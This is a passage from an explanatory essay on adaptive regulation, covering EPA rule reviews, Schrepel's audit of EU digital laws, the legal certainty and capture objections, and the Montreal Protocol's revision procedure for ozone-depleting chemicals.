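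The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) programme of air quality standards comes close to adaptive governance, since the Clean Air Act requires the agency to review the standards every five years. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) describes the process as mature but notes that reviews follow a fixed schedule regardless of the evidence. Most American agencies have a weaker duty under a 1993 presidential order, which tells them to review significant rules periodically. They still put far more effort into predicting a rule's effects than into checking those predictions. A study of 13 EPA rules found that in nearly 70 percent of cases, companies complied in a different way from the one officials had expected.

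For the European Union, Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, checked eight digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against 14 criteria, which cover how officials monitor a law's effects, what prompts a revision, how the law can change and who learns from experience. These are some of the results:

| Feature | Where Schrepel found it |
|---|---|
| Dates for review | Nearly all eight laws, usually every three to five years |
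| Duty to monitor effects | Most of the laws |
| Defined measures of success | Chips Act and AI Act |
| Real-time monitoring | Digital Services Act |
| A body that can propose revisions | AI Act |
| Power for anyone except the European Commission to start a revision | None |

Legislators have therefore adopted the easiest part of the loop, a scheduled review date. Even the Chips Act's indicators, such as private investment and the number of participating companies, go into annual reports and do not trigger any change. Schrepel proposes preset limits that would trigger a review, and would also let governments representing at least 35 percent of the EU's population demand one.

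The audit covers what the laws provide for, not how well they work. Nobody has shown that laws with more of these features lead to better rules. The AI Act does well on several criteria, but its first amendments came through ordinary legislation, prompted by late technical standards and a public scandal.

Schrepel takes two objections to adaptive rules seriously. One is that they threaten legal certainty, because if officials can change a rule whenever they like, companies cannot plan and enforcement can become arbitrary. Schrepel proposes making the process of change predictable, so that companies know in advance when reviews will happen, which measurements matter and how a rule can change. This works well for numerical thresholds but less well for surprises such as ChatGPT, where nobody knew beforehand what to measure.

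The other objection is capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who regulate it. Regulators need companies' data and expertise to revise a rule, and every review gives companies another chance to lobby. Schrepel warns that a law officials can only loosen invites capture and one they can only tighten leads to overregulation, so revision should be possible in both directions. Letting several bodies start a review would also make it harder for an industry to block one by influencing the Commission alone. Companies could still dominate the review itself, since they usually have more money and staff for it than consumer groups do.

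### The Montreal Protocol

Hansen and Tickner list ozone depletion among alleged overreactions because critics in the 1990s dismissed it. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that addressed it, is also the best example of a rule that began as a precaution and then adapted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down the layer of ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, but scientists still disputed its cause when governments agreed on the treaty in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Most scientists accepted that CFCs had caused the hole only in the months after the agreement, as they analysed measurements from aircraft.

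Delaying restrictions on CFCs would have done harm that was, in economic terms, close to irreversible, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Scientists could keep learning without any further use of CFCs by studying the atmosphere.

The treaty has its own procedure for revision:

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years.
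2. The member countries meet every year and can vote to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others voting.
3. The new limit binds every member about six months after official notice of the decision, including those that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it.

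Members soon used this procedure. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had more time, and a fund paid for their switch to other chemicals. Members still have to vote, but regular assessments and rules that take legal effect quickly have made up for much of the lack of an automatic trigger.

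Monitoring draws on atmospheric measurements as well as countries' own reports. In 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, if countries keep their current policies. The harm the Montreal Protocol prevented can only be estimated with simulations. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues calculated that if CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065.

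Agreement was easier because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes, and because members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. One group of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), does not damage ozone, but many HFCs trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The fast procedure covers only chemicals already in the treaty, so members had to negotiate an amendment to add HFCs. They adopted it at Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, and it binds only the countries that ratify it.
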